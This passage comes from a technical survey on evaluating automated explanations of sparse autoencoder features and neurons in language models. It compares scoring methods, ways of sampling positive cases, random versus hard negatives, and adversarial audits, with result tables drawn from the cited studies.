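| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | 676 | 6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 5 | 3,600 | 31,500 |
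| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | 18,700 | 219,100 |

Embedding scoring is far cheaper than any of these, at about 4,000 tokens per feature and 50 dollars per 100,000 features.

Most of the input for detection is the same in every prompt. At five texts per prompt, 100 texts take 20 prompts. Each prompt repeats about 600 tokens of instructions and solved examples, and each text adds about 50. Providers can store the repeated part and charge less for it, but the estimates don't include that saving.

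The price difference is larger if simulation needs a stronger model. When Paulo and colleagues gave different scorers the same explanations, the median fuzzing score was 0.76 with both Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the median simulation score was 0.29 with Llama and 0.33 with Claude. They therefore suggest comparing the cost of fuzzing with Llama 70B to the cost of simulation with Claude. On that comparison, all-at-once simulation is more than 45 times as expensive as fuzzing. Llama 3.1 8B did worse on all three tasks, scoring 0.70 on both detection and fuzzing, so the yes-or-no tasks still need a reasonably capable scorer.

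Because detection and fuzzing take less compute than simulation, researchers can use them to test more features. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared SAEs with transcoders, which are similar networks trained to predict a model component's output from its input. They scored 500 features per network on detection and fuzzing, but only 50 on simulation because it takes more compute. In all five settings where they tested SAEs against transcoders with an added linear connection, the transcoders had higher average scores on all three tasks. With Pythia 160M as the subject model, for example, one SAE scored 70.2% on detection, 74.6% on fuzzing and 0.28 on simulation, while the transcoder it was compared with scored 80.9%, 86.4% and 0.47. Detection and fuzzing therefore led to the same conclusion as simulation, though the differences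 here were large.

### Agreement between tasks and with people

The tasks' scores agree less on individual explanations. Paulo and colleagues scored 800 explanations with every method and computed rank correlations between the scores. They also collected human ratings for 81 explanations.

| | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
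| Detection | 0.73 | | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Simulation | 0.75 | 0.44 | | 0.60 |
| Embedding | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.34 |

Fuzzing is closest to simulation, which makes sense because both depend on finding the right tokens. Embedding and surprisal scoring correlate at 0.79 with each other and are closer to detection, because they judge the text as a whole. Detection and simulation correlate at only 0.44, so switching between them would considerably change which explanations score well. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one method where possible.

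The correlation of 0.73 between fuzzing and detection contrasts with EleutherAI's 2024 experiments, which found no correlation when the explainer had worked from randomly sampled examples. The change in how fuzzing negatives are made may be part of the reason, since fuzzing becomes more like detection if the marked text contains nothing relevant.

People rated how well an explanation fitted a text on a four-point scale, from "not related to the text" to describing the activation of the tokens. Each explanation's rating was an average over at least five texts. Fuzzing correlated best with these ratings, but with only 81 explanations, its lead is uncertain. A rough 95% interval for its correlation runs from 0.55 to 0.79, which includes the correlations for simulation and detection. Embedding and surprisal scoring correlated clearly less well. The scale did not measure whether an explanation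 also fitted texts that don't activate the feature, so people could still give the highest rating to an explanation that was too broad.

Detection and fuzzing also gave nearly the same scores to explanations written by people and those written by Llama 3.1 70B. Median fuzzing scores were 0.75 for the human explanations and 0.76 for Llama's, and both groups scored 0.74 on detection. On simulation, the human explanations scored higher, at 0.36 against 0.29. The human sample covered only 100 features, but the result suggests that the human explanations had some advantage that the yes-or-no tasks missed. They may have been more specific about which tokens activate a feature, a detail missing from the explanation about web addresses.

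### Other yes-or-no tests

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes two related tests, with a warning to treat them as preliminary work. In both, Claude is the scorer and sees, instead of a written explanation, examples of text that activate the feature. The tests therefore measure how predictable the feature is from its examples, and a poorly worded explanation can't lower the score.

The contrastive test uses pairs of sentences written by a language model. One sentence involves a concept, such as photosynthesis, sarcasm or a beached whale, and the other leaves it out but is otherwise as similar as possible. The scorer has to identify which sentence the feature fires on, in pairs where it fires on only one. Anthropic designed the test because features often don't fire as their apparent meaning suggests. A "flower" feature, for instance, might fire on a description of one kind of flower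 but not another. One version of the score gives more weight to pairs in which the feature fires strongly.

In the sort test, the scorer sees the strongest examples for two features and one more text, and judges which feature the text is more likely to activate. This can show whether features with similar meanings are distinguishable, but the version Anthropic used to compare SAEs paired features at random. Random pairs usually have little in common, which makes the question easier. Guessing is right half the time in both tests.

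*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of eight evaluations for SAEs, includes a test similar to detection. It samples 1,000 features per SAE and uses GPT-4o mini to explain each one. To score an explanation, the model receives it along with 14 shuffled texts of up to 128 tokens each. Two are the texts that activate the feature most strongly, two are other activating texts chosen with a preference for strong activations, and ten are random. The model predicts which of the 14 activate the feature, and the score is plain accuracy. If none of the ten random texts activates the feature, answering no every time scores 10/14, or 0.71. A SAEBench score of 0.80 is therefore much less impressive than a balanced accuracy of 0.80.

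The SAEBench score is repeatable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) scored one Gemma 2 2B SAE five times with different random seeds and found a mean of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004. Chanin estimates that two SAEs scored once each must differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. But when Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design, three times each, the scores were not enough to distinguish the variants confidently. Similarly, Anthropic's 2024 tests showed that several new SAE designs were better than the standard one, but the tests probably weren't precise enough to rank the new designs against each other.

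## Positive cases: strong, weak and unseen activations

Simulation, detection and fuzzing all need positive cases. Some researchers have a language model write them, but most take them from a corpus. For a common feature, a corpus contains far more activating snippets than a test can use, and their activations range from barely above zero to the feature's maximum. An explanation may fit the strong activations and fail on the weak ones, so the score depends on which snippets the researchers pick.

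### Drawing positives from a corpus

Rare features provide few positive cases to choose from. In the SAE with 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that about 30% of features per layer fired no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens of web text. Their pipeline needs 140 activating snippets per feature, so features this rare can run short, especially if several firings fall in the same snippet. With text from the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, the share fell to 15%.

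When there are enough snippets, the simplest choice is the top examples, those with the highest activations. Researchers can also draw at random from all the activating snippets. Or they can rank the snippets by activation, split the ranking into deciles (ten groups of equal size), and draw the same number from each. For their human ratings, Bricken and colleagues divided the range from zero to the feature's maximum activation into 11 intervals of equal width and sampled evenly across them.

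Deciles and equal-width intervals sound alike, but they can produce very different test sets. Take an invented feature that fires in 1,000 snippets and has a maximum activation of 10. The highest activation is below 2 in 800 of the snippets, between 2 and 8 in 190, and above 8 in only 10. A test set of 20 positives would contain, on average:

| Method | Below 2 | 2 to 8 | Above 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
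| Top examples | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Random activating examples | 16 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Two from each decile | 16 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Four from each of five equal-width intervals | 4 | 12 | 4 |

Random and decile sampling select the same mix of strong and weak activations on average, but the mix varies less between draws with deciles. If a feature mostly fires weakly, both methods mostly test weak activations. Sampling from equal-width activation intervals gives strong activations much more weight than their frequency would.

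Bricken and colleagues wanted to cover the whole range of activations because many neurons seem to respond to only one thing in their top examples but actually respond to several unrelated things. Their automated test used 60 examples of nine tokens each. Half came from across the range, with extra examples from the top interval. The other half was random text and text that contained the tokens that most strongly activate the feature, but in other contexts.

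Researchers can correct for such oversampling with weights, which makes the score represent ordinary text fairly but leaves it a poor measure of whether the explanation fits the positives. Bricken and colleagues tried giving each token from random text a weight of 1. Each token from an interval got a weight equal to the share of all tokens on which the feature fires, multiplied by the share of its activations in that interval. If a feature fires on one token in 10,000, tokens from an interval with 5% of its activations get a weight of 0.000005. Nearly the whole score comes from random text where the feature is silent, so a simulator can do well by almost always predicting zero, and even a small false positive rate lowers the score sharply.

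### Overfitting to the strongest examples

Suppose again that the "stop" feature fires strongly after "don't" and weakly after "won't". If "don't stop" is common in the corpus, it will fill the list of top examples. The explainer is given only these examples, so it writes "stop after don't". If the test positives are also top examples, they all contain "don't stop", and recall is 1.0. In the detection example, where 40 of the 100 positives contained "won't stop", the same explanation had a recall of only 0.6.

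This is a form of overfitting, in which a rule fits the examples it was based on but not the rest. New snippets don't help if they come from the same end of the activation range. OpenAI's top-and-random test has this weakness.

Paulo and colleagues measured the effect on more than 500 features from the Gemma SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations from top examples, from random activating examples, and from examples spread evenly over the activation distribution. Each test had ten positives from every decile and 100 negatives. The median scores were:

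| Examples given to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random activating | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Evenly spread | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Explanations written from random examples and from evenly spread examples scored nearly the same, as expected, because the two sets of examples are similar. Explanations written from top examples were more accurate on negatives but less accurate on weaker activations, especially in the lowest deciles, where the other explanations also did worse but by a smaller margin. The overall scores differ by only a few hundredths because the gain on negatives partly offsets the loss on positives. A test with only strong positives would not have shown the drop on weak activations.

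By contrast, embedding scores were highest for explanations written from top examples. This may be because those explanations are shorter and more focused on a topic, which makes them better search queries.

An explanation based only on a feature's top examples can be too narrow. For one feature in layer 8, the top examples led to an explanation about buffers, things that separate or protect. A sample from the whole distribution led to an explanation that also included cushions, zones, and words such as "buff" and "Buffy". This broader explanation scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.80 and 0.74 for the narrow one.

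For a feature in layer 32, the explainer wrote a vague description from the broad sample, about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. This scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely above chance. From the top examples, it wrote that the feature responds to food, often leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both tasks. A score of 0.89 on this test requires accepting at least 78 of the 100 positives, so the food explanation must have covered many weak activations too, even though the explainer found the pattern only in the strong examples.

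A mixture may therefore work better than either extreme. Bricken and colleagues gave their explainer ten examples from the top interval, two from each of 12 other intervals, some random text, and examples of the top tokens in different contexts.

EleutherAI had found in 2024 that explanations of GPT-2 features also scored worse when they were based only on top examples. The group noted that scores should rise when the explainer's examples resemble the test examples. The same reasoning limits what we can conclude from the later experiment. Explanations from broad samples scored higher there, but the test's positives were equally broad, and random negatives rarely expose an explanation that is too broad. Explanations from top examples might have scored higher on a test that gave more weight to strong activations. Which test is fairer depends on how much weak activations should count.

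### Should weak activations count?

Strong activations are easier to explain than weak ones. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. Arabic script accounts for 98% of the tokens with activations above 5, but only 25% of those on which the feature is barely active. The explanation "Arabic script" would therefore miss three-quarters of the positive tokens drawn from the weakest activations, even though it is hard to think of a better short description.

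*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) found a similar decline in Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations for each of four features on a scale from 0 (the description is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the description cleanly identifies the activating text). The strongest activations all matched their descriptions well, and the match worsened as activations weakened. The researchers chose these features because they were easy to interpret, so ordinary features may well do worse.

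There are good reasons to treat some weak activations as noise. An SAE separates a model's features imperfectly, and features that overlap in the model's internal space can interfere with each other. Templeton and colleagues expect very weak activations to mean little. They had observed that zeroing activations below a threshold can make features more specific without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse. They also argue that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. Bricken and colleagues compared an Arabic feature with its match in a second model, trained from a different random start. The match was more specific at low activations, which suggests that some of the first feature's weak activity was an accident of training.

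Weak activations carry some information as well as noise. Of the Arabic feature's weakest activations, 25% are on Arabic script, about 190 times the 0.13% expected by chance. Templeton and colleagues suggest that a weak activation may mean the model is less confident, or that the text is about something related. Their Golden Gate Bridge feature seems to fire weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. A feature for transport infrastructure, such as tunnels and ferries, fires weakly on instructions about which holes to put parts through.

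Sometimes the description is wrong. Bricken and colleagues compared another feature with an automatic rule that recognised DNA as strings of the letters A, T, C and G. The two often disagreed at low activations. But in a random sample of the disagreements, all but two examples were DNA, written with spaces or other characters that the rule didn't allow. Dismissing the weak activations as noise would have counted the rule's errors against the feature.

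Weak activations should be tested, but a failure on them should count less against an explanation than a failure on strong ones. Reporting accuracy for each decile lets readers separate the two kinds of failure, which an average over all deciles combines. Paulo and colleagues did this in their transcoder study, with five positives per decile. Accuracy fell more slowly toward the weak end for transcoders than for SAEs, and they took this as a sign that transcoder features probably keep one meaning over more of their range. They used the same explainer and scorer for both kinds of network, so the difference probably comes from the features themselves.

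### What "held-out" has to mean

Test positives of any strength must be new to the explainer. Different snippets can still be too similar if they come from the same document. A 256-token sequence contains eight 32-token snippets, and two from one article about a football club will probably share names and phrases. If the explainer's examples include one and the test includes the other, an explanation that mentions the club can succeed without describing the feature in general. Researchers should therefore split the corpus by document before drawing any examples, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* does with its separate sets of articles.

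Splitting by document doesn't remove copies, because many web documents repeat the same passages, such as software licences, cookie notices and news agency stories. A model computes the same activations whenever it reads the same text, so copies rank next to each other, and a long list of top examples may contain only a few distinct passages. Bricken and colleagues removed repeated examples and dropped the few features that had fewer than 20 left. Near-duplicates, such as two licences with different dates, need a looser comparison than an exact match.

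Leaks can also come from the code that draws the examples. A computer's "random" numbers follow a fixed sequence that depends on a starting number, the seed. If a program resets the seed to the same value before two draws, both draws use the same sequence and may select some of the same items. In 2026, Chen found that EleutherAI's delphi library did this when drawing the explainer's examples and the test examples. For every feature Chen checked, the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 test examples.

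Chen came across the overlap while rebuilding delphi's sampling procedure and did not measure its effect on scores. For a rough upper limit, suppose all 50 examples are positives, and an explanation covers all ten seen ones and 70% of the 40 unseen ones. Its measured recall is (10 + 0.7 × 40) / 50, or 0.76 instead of 0.70, which raises balanced accuracy by 0.03. The real effect is probably smaller, because a one-sentence explanation can't include the details of ten snippets. But median fuzzing scores also differ by 0.03 between explanations from top examples and those from random ones, so a leak of this size could matter when researchers compare methods.

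### When the corpus changes

Even a perfect split leaves the explainer's examples and the test positives in the same corpus, where a neuron may show only one of its patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues, whose study of BERT included the neuron with top Quora sentences about song meanings, examined 25 neurons in four corpora: Quora questions, two sets of text from Wikipedia, and online novels. They found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, and called this an "interpretability illusion" because each corpus alone suggested a single clear meaning.

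They trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences in its internal space, where similar sentences lie close together and each corpus occupies its own region. The sentences in one corpus that most activate a neuron therefore tend to resemble each other, whether or not the neuron tracks what they share. They also checked how the frequency of individual words changed as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single corpus, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily for about a quarter of neuron-word pairs. Only 7.4% of pairs showed a steady change in both the novels and one of the Wikipedia sets, and for some of those, the frequency rose in one corpus and fell in the other.

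A neuron's top examples in one corpus may not be strong activations compared with those in another. When the researchers compared the ten highest activations in each pair of corpora, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, all ten top sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more than any sentence from the other. A researcher who used only the corpus with the weaker activations would unknowingly describe moderate ones.

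These results come from neurons in BERT's final layer, with one activation per sentence. SAE features are inactive on most text, so they may be less prone to the illusion, but the BERT results don't show whether they are. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets. For explanations, a simple way to do this is to draw the positives from a corpus that wasn't given to the explainer. Positives from Wikipedia, for instance, would have shown that "song titles" was wrong.

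## Negative cases: random text and near misses from a corpus

Positive cases can show that an explanation is too narrow, but negative cases are needed to show that it is too broad. The easiest negatives to collect are random snippets on which the feature is inactive, and both *DECODE* and van der Ben and colleagues still used them to score explanations in 2026. However, a random snippet rarely contains anything that an overly broad explanation could wrongly match.

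### Why random negatives miss broad explanations

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, tested each explanation on 50 texts that activate the feature and 50 random texts that don't. One explanation, which begins "The verb 'search' or its variants", got perfect scores. Yet one of the activating texts is a list of book titles in which "Search" appears twice, and the feature activates on only one of them. The feature must depend on something besides the word, but the random negatives didn't reveal this, probably because few or none of them contained "search".

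The "2000 and 2001" example from Huang and colleagues, in which the neuron fires only on "2000", shows how unlikely random text is to expose such an error. If a share p of excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of k random excerpts does is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

When p is small, this is roughly k × p. The earlier calculation for simulation assumed that 1% of excerpts contain "2001", which is high for a single number. At 0.1%, five random excerpts would expose the error only 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, of the time. A test with 100 random negatives would expose it 9.5% of the time, and reaching 95% would take about 3,000 negatives. Even when a test exposes the error, the penalty is small, since wrongly accepting one negative in 100 lowers balanced accuracy by 0.005. Huang and colleagues instead sample text that fits the explanation, so about half of the test cases contain "2001".

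Paulo and colleagues expect the weakness of random negatives to matter more as SAEs get larger and their features more specific. Hard negatives are the usual remedy. Suppose the "stop" feature has the same 100 positives as before, 60 with "don't stop" and 40 with "won't stop", and researchers replace 100 random negatives with 100 snippets that contain "stop" in other contexts. With invented counts, the scores are:

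| Explanation | Positives accepted | Random negatives accepted | Hard negatives accepted | Balanced accuracy, random | Balanced accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the word stop" | 100 | 1 | 95 | 0.995 | 0.525 |
| "stop after don't" | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

When hard negatives replace random ones, the score of the broad explanation, "the word stop", drops from nearly perfect to nearly chance, while the score of the narrow one, "stop after don't", does not change. The narrow explanation now scores higher, so a researcher choosing between the two would pick it instead of the broad one.

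### Mining hard negatives

One way to find hard negatives is to search for non-activating text that is similar in meaning to a feature's activating examples. EleutherAI's *Delphi* library can embed both kinds of snippet and use a search index to find the non-activating ones closest to the activating ones. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) applies a variant of this to crosscoders, relatives of SAEs trained on two models at once. It joins all of a feature's activating examples into one string, embeds the string, and ranks non-activating passages by their similarity to it.

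The crosscoder paper describes the resulting task as strictly harder than one with random negatives. That should be true when an explanation names a topic, because it might wrongly accept other text on that topic. It is less clear for features that depend on a word or on grammar, for the same reason that embedding scoring does badly on them. The text closest in meaning to "we won't stop until we win" may be "we will keep going to the end", which doesn't contain "stop". The broad explanation would correctly reject it and keep its high score. Joining the examples is also risky when a feature responds to two unrelated things, because the embedding of the joined string mixes them and the nearest text may resemble neither.

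A second approach finds near misses using the SAE's decoder matrix V. Each feature has a column in V, called its decoder direction, which is what the feature contributes to the reconstructed state when it fires. Researchers find the features whose decoder directions have the highest cosine similarity to that of the feature under test, then collect text on which those features fire. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. EleutherAI took the idea from feature splitting, in which a larger SAE has several specific features in place of a smaller SAE's single broad feature. Text that activates one of the specific features makes a good near miss for the others.

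*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes a suitable pair of features in an SAE for Pythia-160M, one that fires on "they" and one that fires on "he/she". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.759, but the two never fired together in a fresh sample of text. If the first feature were explained as "third-person pronouns", a scorer using that explanation would predict that it fires on the second feature's text, and every such prediction would be wrong.

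Neighbouring features don't supply every near miss. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a feature that seems to respond to words starting with "S" but doesn't fire on "short", because a separate feature for "short" fires instead. The paper calls this absorption. A sentence containing "short" therefore fits the explanation "words starting with S" but is a true negative. Searching by decoder similarity might not find it. The "short" feature had only about a fifth of the main feature's similarity to the direction that best detects initial "S", so the two may not be close neighbours. It is also debatable how much this wrong prediction should count against the explanation, since no brief description could list every absorbed word and the error comes mainly from the SAE.

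The third approach uses the same token in another context. Researchers list the tokens on which the feature fires most, then search the corpus for snippets that contain those tokens but do not activate the feature. Bricken and colleagues included such text in their 2023 test. *SAGE* (2025) illustrates what this approach can reveal, although its sentences were written for the test rather than taken from a corpus. A feature that fires on locks in program code, such as Python's RLock, did not fire on "He turned the lock on the door."

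For the "stop" feature, searching by token is the most direct way to find "bus stop" and "stop at the lights". But it would never find the error in "2000 and 2001", because it only covers tokens the neuron fires on, and the neuron doesn't fire on "2001". Searching by token also helps little when a feature fires on common tokens in a particular kind of text. If a feature fires on commas in legal contracts, nearly any snippet with a comma qualifies as a negative, and the test is hardly harder than a random one. Sometimes the search finds nothing because the feature fires wherever the token occurs, in which case an explanation that names only the token is correct.

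### Negatives with the wrong label

Searching for text that resembles the positives also tends to find text that should have counted as positive. In 2024, EleutherAI tried detection with the top examples of the ten nearest features as negatives, and balanced accuracy fell from over 80% to about chance. This suggests that the explanations did not distinguish a feature from its neighbours, but mislabelled negatives could also have lowered the score. Similar features often fire on the same text, and EleutherAI had not filtered out those cases, so a scorer that correctly accepted such text was marked wrong. Accuracy recovered as the negatives came from more distant features, which fits either cause, because more distant features have less similar text and probably also fire together less often.

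Filtering is simple in principle, because the pipeline has already recorded the activations. Researchers keep a neighbour's text only if the feature under test does not fire anywhere in the snippet. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* gives another pair of features, from an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with a cosine similarity of 0.794. Both fire on about 9% of the text on which at least one of them fires. Without a filter, the test would include text from that overlap, mislabelled as negative.

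Negatives can also include positions where the feature fires weakly. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) studies features in a model that reads proteins, with amino acids in place of words. For each feature, it sets a threshold at the 80th percentile of the non-zero activations. Positions above the threshold are positives, and those below it but above zero are "hard negatives", so 80% of the positions where the feature fires count as negatives. This makes sense if weak activations are mostly noise and the aim is to predict strong ones. But an explanation that correctly covers the feature's whole range will do badly on these negatives, because the feature is active on them rather than at zero.

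An activation threshold is more likely to distort scores when negatives are mined by similarity. Suppose the "stop" feature has an activation of 8 after "don't" and 1 after "won't", and researchers count it as firing only above 2. Every "won't stop" snippet then counts as a negative, and a similarity search will pick these snippets first because they look like the positives. If they make up 40 of 100 hard negatives, the explanation "stop after don't or won't" scores 0.80 even if the scorer applies it perfectly, while "stop after don't" scores 1.0. It is safer to use only snippets with an activation of exactly zero as negatives and to leave out those between zero and the threshold.

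### How far scores fall

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) reports scores with both kinds of negative for SAEs on eight models. It uses up to 50 positives per feature, 50 random negatives, and up to 50 hard negatives, on which the feature is silent but one with a similar decoder direction fires. The filter for features that fire together is therefore built in. The scorer's confidence in "yes" over "no" ranks the texts, and the score is the AUROC. Two models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small, took turns as explainer and scorer. For 100 randomly chosen features per SAE, the mean scores were:

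| Subject model | Qwen explains: random | Qwen explains: hard | Mistral explains: random | Mistral explains: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.672 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.723 | 0.641 | 0.704 | 0.638 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 | 0.734 | 0.665 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 | 0.791 | 0.713 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.670 | 0.764 | 0.673 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
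| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 | 0.708 | 0.786 | 0.705 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.777 | 0.675 |

With hard negatives, the average score over the eight models falls from 0.79 to 0.68 when Qwen writes the explanations, and from 0.76 to 0.68 when Mistral does. This removes between 30% and 40% of the apparent margin over chance. The explanations still contain some information that distinguishes a feature from its neighbours, so the result is much less discouraging than EleutherAI's in 2024. The filter probably explains part of the difference, though the models and the scoring changed too.

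Scores are lower with hard negatives in 63 of the paper's 64 comparisons, which also cover SAEs trained by a modified method and the 100 features in each SAE whose removal most damages the model's predictions. The exception is the set of 100 such features in Qwen-2.5-7B's standard SAE, whose score rose from 0.586 to 0.625 with Mistral as the explainer. Those explanations already scored close to chance, so their score had little room to fall.

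Hard negatives also change some comparisons between SAEs. With random negatives, features from Gemma-2-9B appear easier to explain than features from GPT-2, by 0.080 with one explainer and 0.063 with the other. With hard negatives, both gaps are within 0.003 of zero. The features may still differ in how easy they are to explain, because the two SAEs differ in size. The Gemma SAE has 14,336 features and the GPT-2 SAE has 3,072, and a larger SAE is likely to contain closer neighbours, which would make its hard negatives harder.

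The paper's own proposal allows a fairer comparison, between SAEs of the same size on the same model. It modifies training to remove the single direction that dominates the model's internal states. Among the most damaging features, this raised scores on random negatives in all five models, whichever model wrote the explanations. With Mistral as the explainer, the gains on random negatives were between 0.05 and 0.11, but on hard negatives only Pythia-1.4B kept its full gain. Two of the other models gained 0.03 or less, and the remaining two gained nothing. With Qwen as the explainer, all five models still gained on hard negatives, but by less. The evidence that the new method makes these features easier to explain is therefore weaker than the random negatives alone suggest.

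A similar contrast appears outside explanation scoring. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained small add-ons that make a language model produce certain words after a particular three-digit code. The add-ons responded to 0.1% of other codes but to 4.5% of near-miss codes. Testing them only on the other codes would have understated their response rate to near-miss codes by a factor of 45.

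### Showing hard negatives to the explainer

When explanations are too broad, one reason may be that the explainer's prompt contains no examples where the feature is inactive. If the prompt contains only snippets with "don't stop" and "won't stop", nothing in it indicates whether "bus stop" would also activate the feature. EleutherAI therefore added a contrastive explainer to the library, which includes hard negatives in the prompt alongside the positives (up to five negatives in the documentation's example). This is meant to make the explainer leave out properties that the negatives share with the positives and, in this case, mention the words before "stop".

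Showing the explainer near misses is sensible because the contrast with them often defines the feature. But the negatives, like the positives, must be held out. If the explainer and the test both use the closest snippets that don't activate the feature, they may use the same ones. Even with separate snippets, an explainer that has seen several near misses about bus stops may write "stop, except for places where buses halt". That explanation would score well if many of the test negatives were also about bus stops, but it wouldn't describe the feature any better. Finding the test negatives by another method, or in another corpus, would help expose this problem.

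The library also switches to the contrastive explainer automatically when the user selects embedding-based negatives. The harder test should lower the score, but the explanations may improve, which should raise it. Comparing that run with an ordinary one can't separate these two effects. To separate them, researchers need to write explanations with and without hard negatives, then test both sets on both random and hard negatives.

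### Why hard negatives are not enough

A test with only hard negatives also misses some errors, because these snippets don't represent the text that a feature normally processes. For example, the explanation "text containing don't or won't" for the "stop" feature matches all 100 positives and almost none of the hard negatives, since few snippets about bus stops contain either word. If it matches two of the 100 hard negatives, it scores 0.99, far above the 0.525 for "the word stop". But it also matches "don't worry", "won't fit" and many other phrases that don't activate the feature. Random negatives would include some of these phrases because the two words are common.

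Low scores on hard negatives are also easy to misread. The explanation "the word stop" rules out the great majority of ordinary text and gives a reader a useful rough idea of the feature, even though it scores only 0.525. It fails only to distinguish the uses of "stop" that activate the feature from those that don't.

Tests therefore need both kinds of negative, but pooling them in one score loses much of the benefit. With 100 of each, the explanation "the word stop" would wrongly match 96 of the 200 negatives and have a balanced accuracy of 0.76. An explanation that makes moderate errors everywhere could get the same score. Separate scores of 0.995 on random text and 0.525 on near misses show that the explanation has the right word but the wrong context.

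## Adversarial cases: tests written to break an explanation

A corpus search can only find near misses that are already in the corpus. In adversarial testing, a person or a language model reads the explanation, writes new texts for which the explanation clearly implies whether the feature should fire, and runs the subject model on them to check. For example, a test sentence containing "2001" reveals the error in the explanation "year 2000 and 2001", which random excerpts usually miss.

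These tests don't need a scorer, because the writer has already decided what the explanation predicts for each text. The result therefore depends on how well the writer understood the explanation.

### An audit of high-scoring explanations

In 2023, Huang and colleagues audited OpenAI's neuron explanations. They drew 300 at random from about 1,700 that OpenAI's simulation method had rated highly, with scores of at least 0.8. They then built two test sets for each neuron.

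The precision test used GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and write a sentence around each one. For an explanation about "appreciation, importance, or overlooking", the list included "grateful", "vital" and "neglect". The explanation counted as correct for a sentence if the neuron's activation was above zero on any token of the listed word or phrase.

A writer who works only from the explanation can't discover what it leaves out, so the researchers measured recall by searching a large corpus for strings on which the neuron fired and having GPT-3.5 judge whether each string fit the explanation. The prompt they print gives GPT-3.5 only a list of words, without the surrounding sentences. That works for an explanation that names a kind of word, but not for one that depends on context, such as "stop after don't".

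The researchers checked the test sets by hand and found more than 95% of the sentences valid. Most mistakes involved spelling, which GPT-3.5 judges poorly because it processes tokens instead of letters, so the researchers used a pattern-matching program for explanations about spelling. They also removed sentences that were wrong or ambiguous.

For each neuron, the researchers combined precision, which averaged 0.64, and recall, which averaged 0.50, in the F1 score. It is high only if both are high:

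F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The explanations had a mean F1 of 0.56. Pairing them with random neurons lowered it to 0.00, so the explanations contain information about their own neurons. Replacing the threshold of zero with a fitted one raised the mean only to 0.60, which suggests that the threshold caused little of the error. Explanations about the form of words, such as their spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

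One neuron's explanation was "days of the week". The neuron fired on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a weekly music class, but not on "Thursday" in a sentence that began "Thursday is usually reserved for". The days it missed did not follow the word "on", and it fired consistently on "Google" and "Facebook" when they did. The neuron seems to respond partly to a preceding "on", which the explanation omits.

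The explanation "color-related words" also failed in both directions. The neuron fired on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta". The printed prompt for this explanation lists 20 words that activated a neuron, and GPT-3.5 accepted only five of them, including "green" and "silver". The other 15 included "north", "narrow" and "grandchildren".

Across the 300 explanations, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation score, so within this group a higher simulation score did not indicate a more accurate explanation. But all 300 had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range weakens any correlation. The audit included no low-scoring explanations, so the two measures might still agree on whether an explanation is good or useless.

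### Generation scoring

In 2024, EleutherAI tried a simpler version called generation scoring. A language model reads the explanation and writes ten texts that should activate the feature, and the score is the number that do. EleutherAI tested 300 explanations of GPT-2 SAE features, and a significant fraction failed to produce activating sentences. The group suggested that the model may have been bad at writing such sentences, or that the explanations may have left out necessary context.

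Some versions measure how strongly the texts activate the feature instead of counting successes. Atkinson and Feucht describe a 2023 method called SASC, which compares the average activation on texts written from the explanation with the average on unrelated text. It divides the difference by the standard deviation of the activations, so a score of 1 means the texts written from the explanation average one standard deviation higher than the unrelated text.

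An explanation can do well at prediction and badly at generation. *SAGE* measured both for features from three models, with ten features in each of four layers per model. Its "generative accuracy" is the share of written sentences that push the feature above half of the highest activation in its top ten examples. Its "predictive accuracy" is a simulation score on held-out text. The averages over the 12 layers are:

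| Source of the explanations | Generative accuracy | Predictive accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's method | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| *SAGE*'s method | 0.59 | 0.71 |

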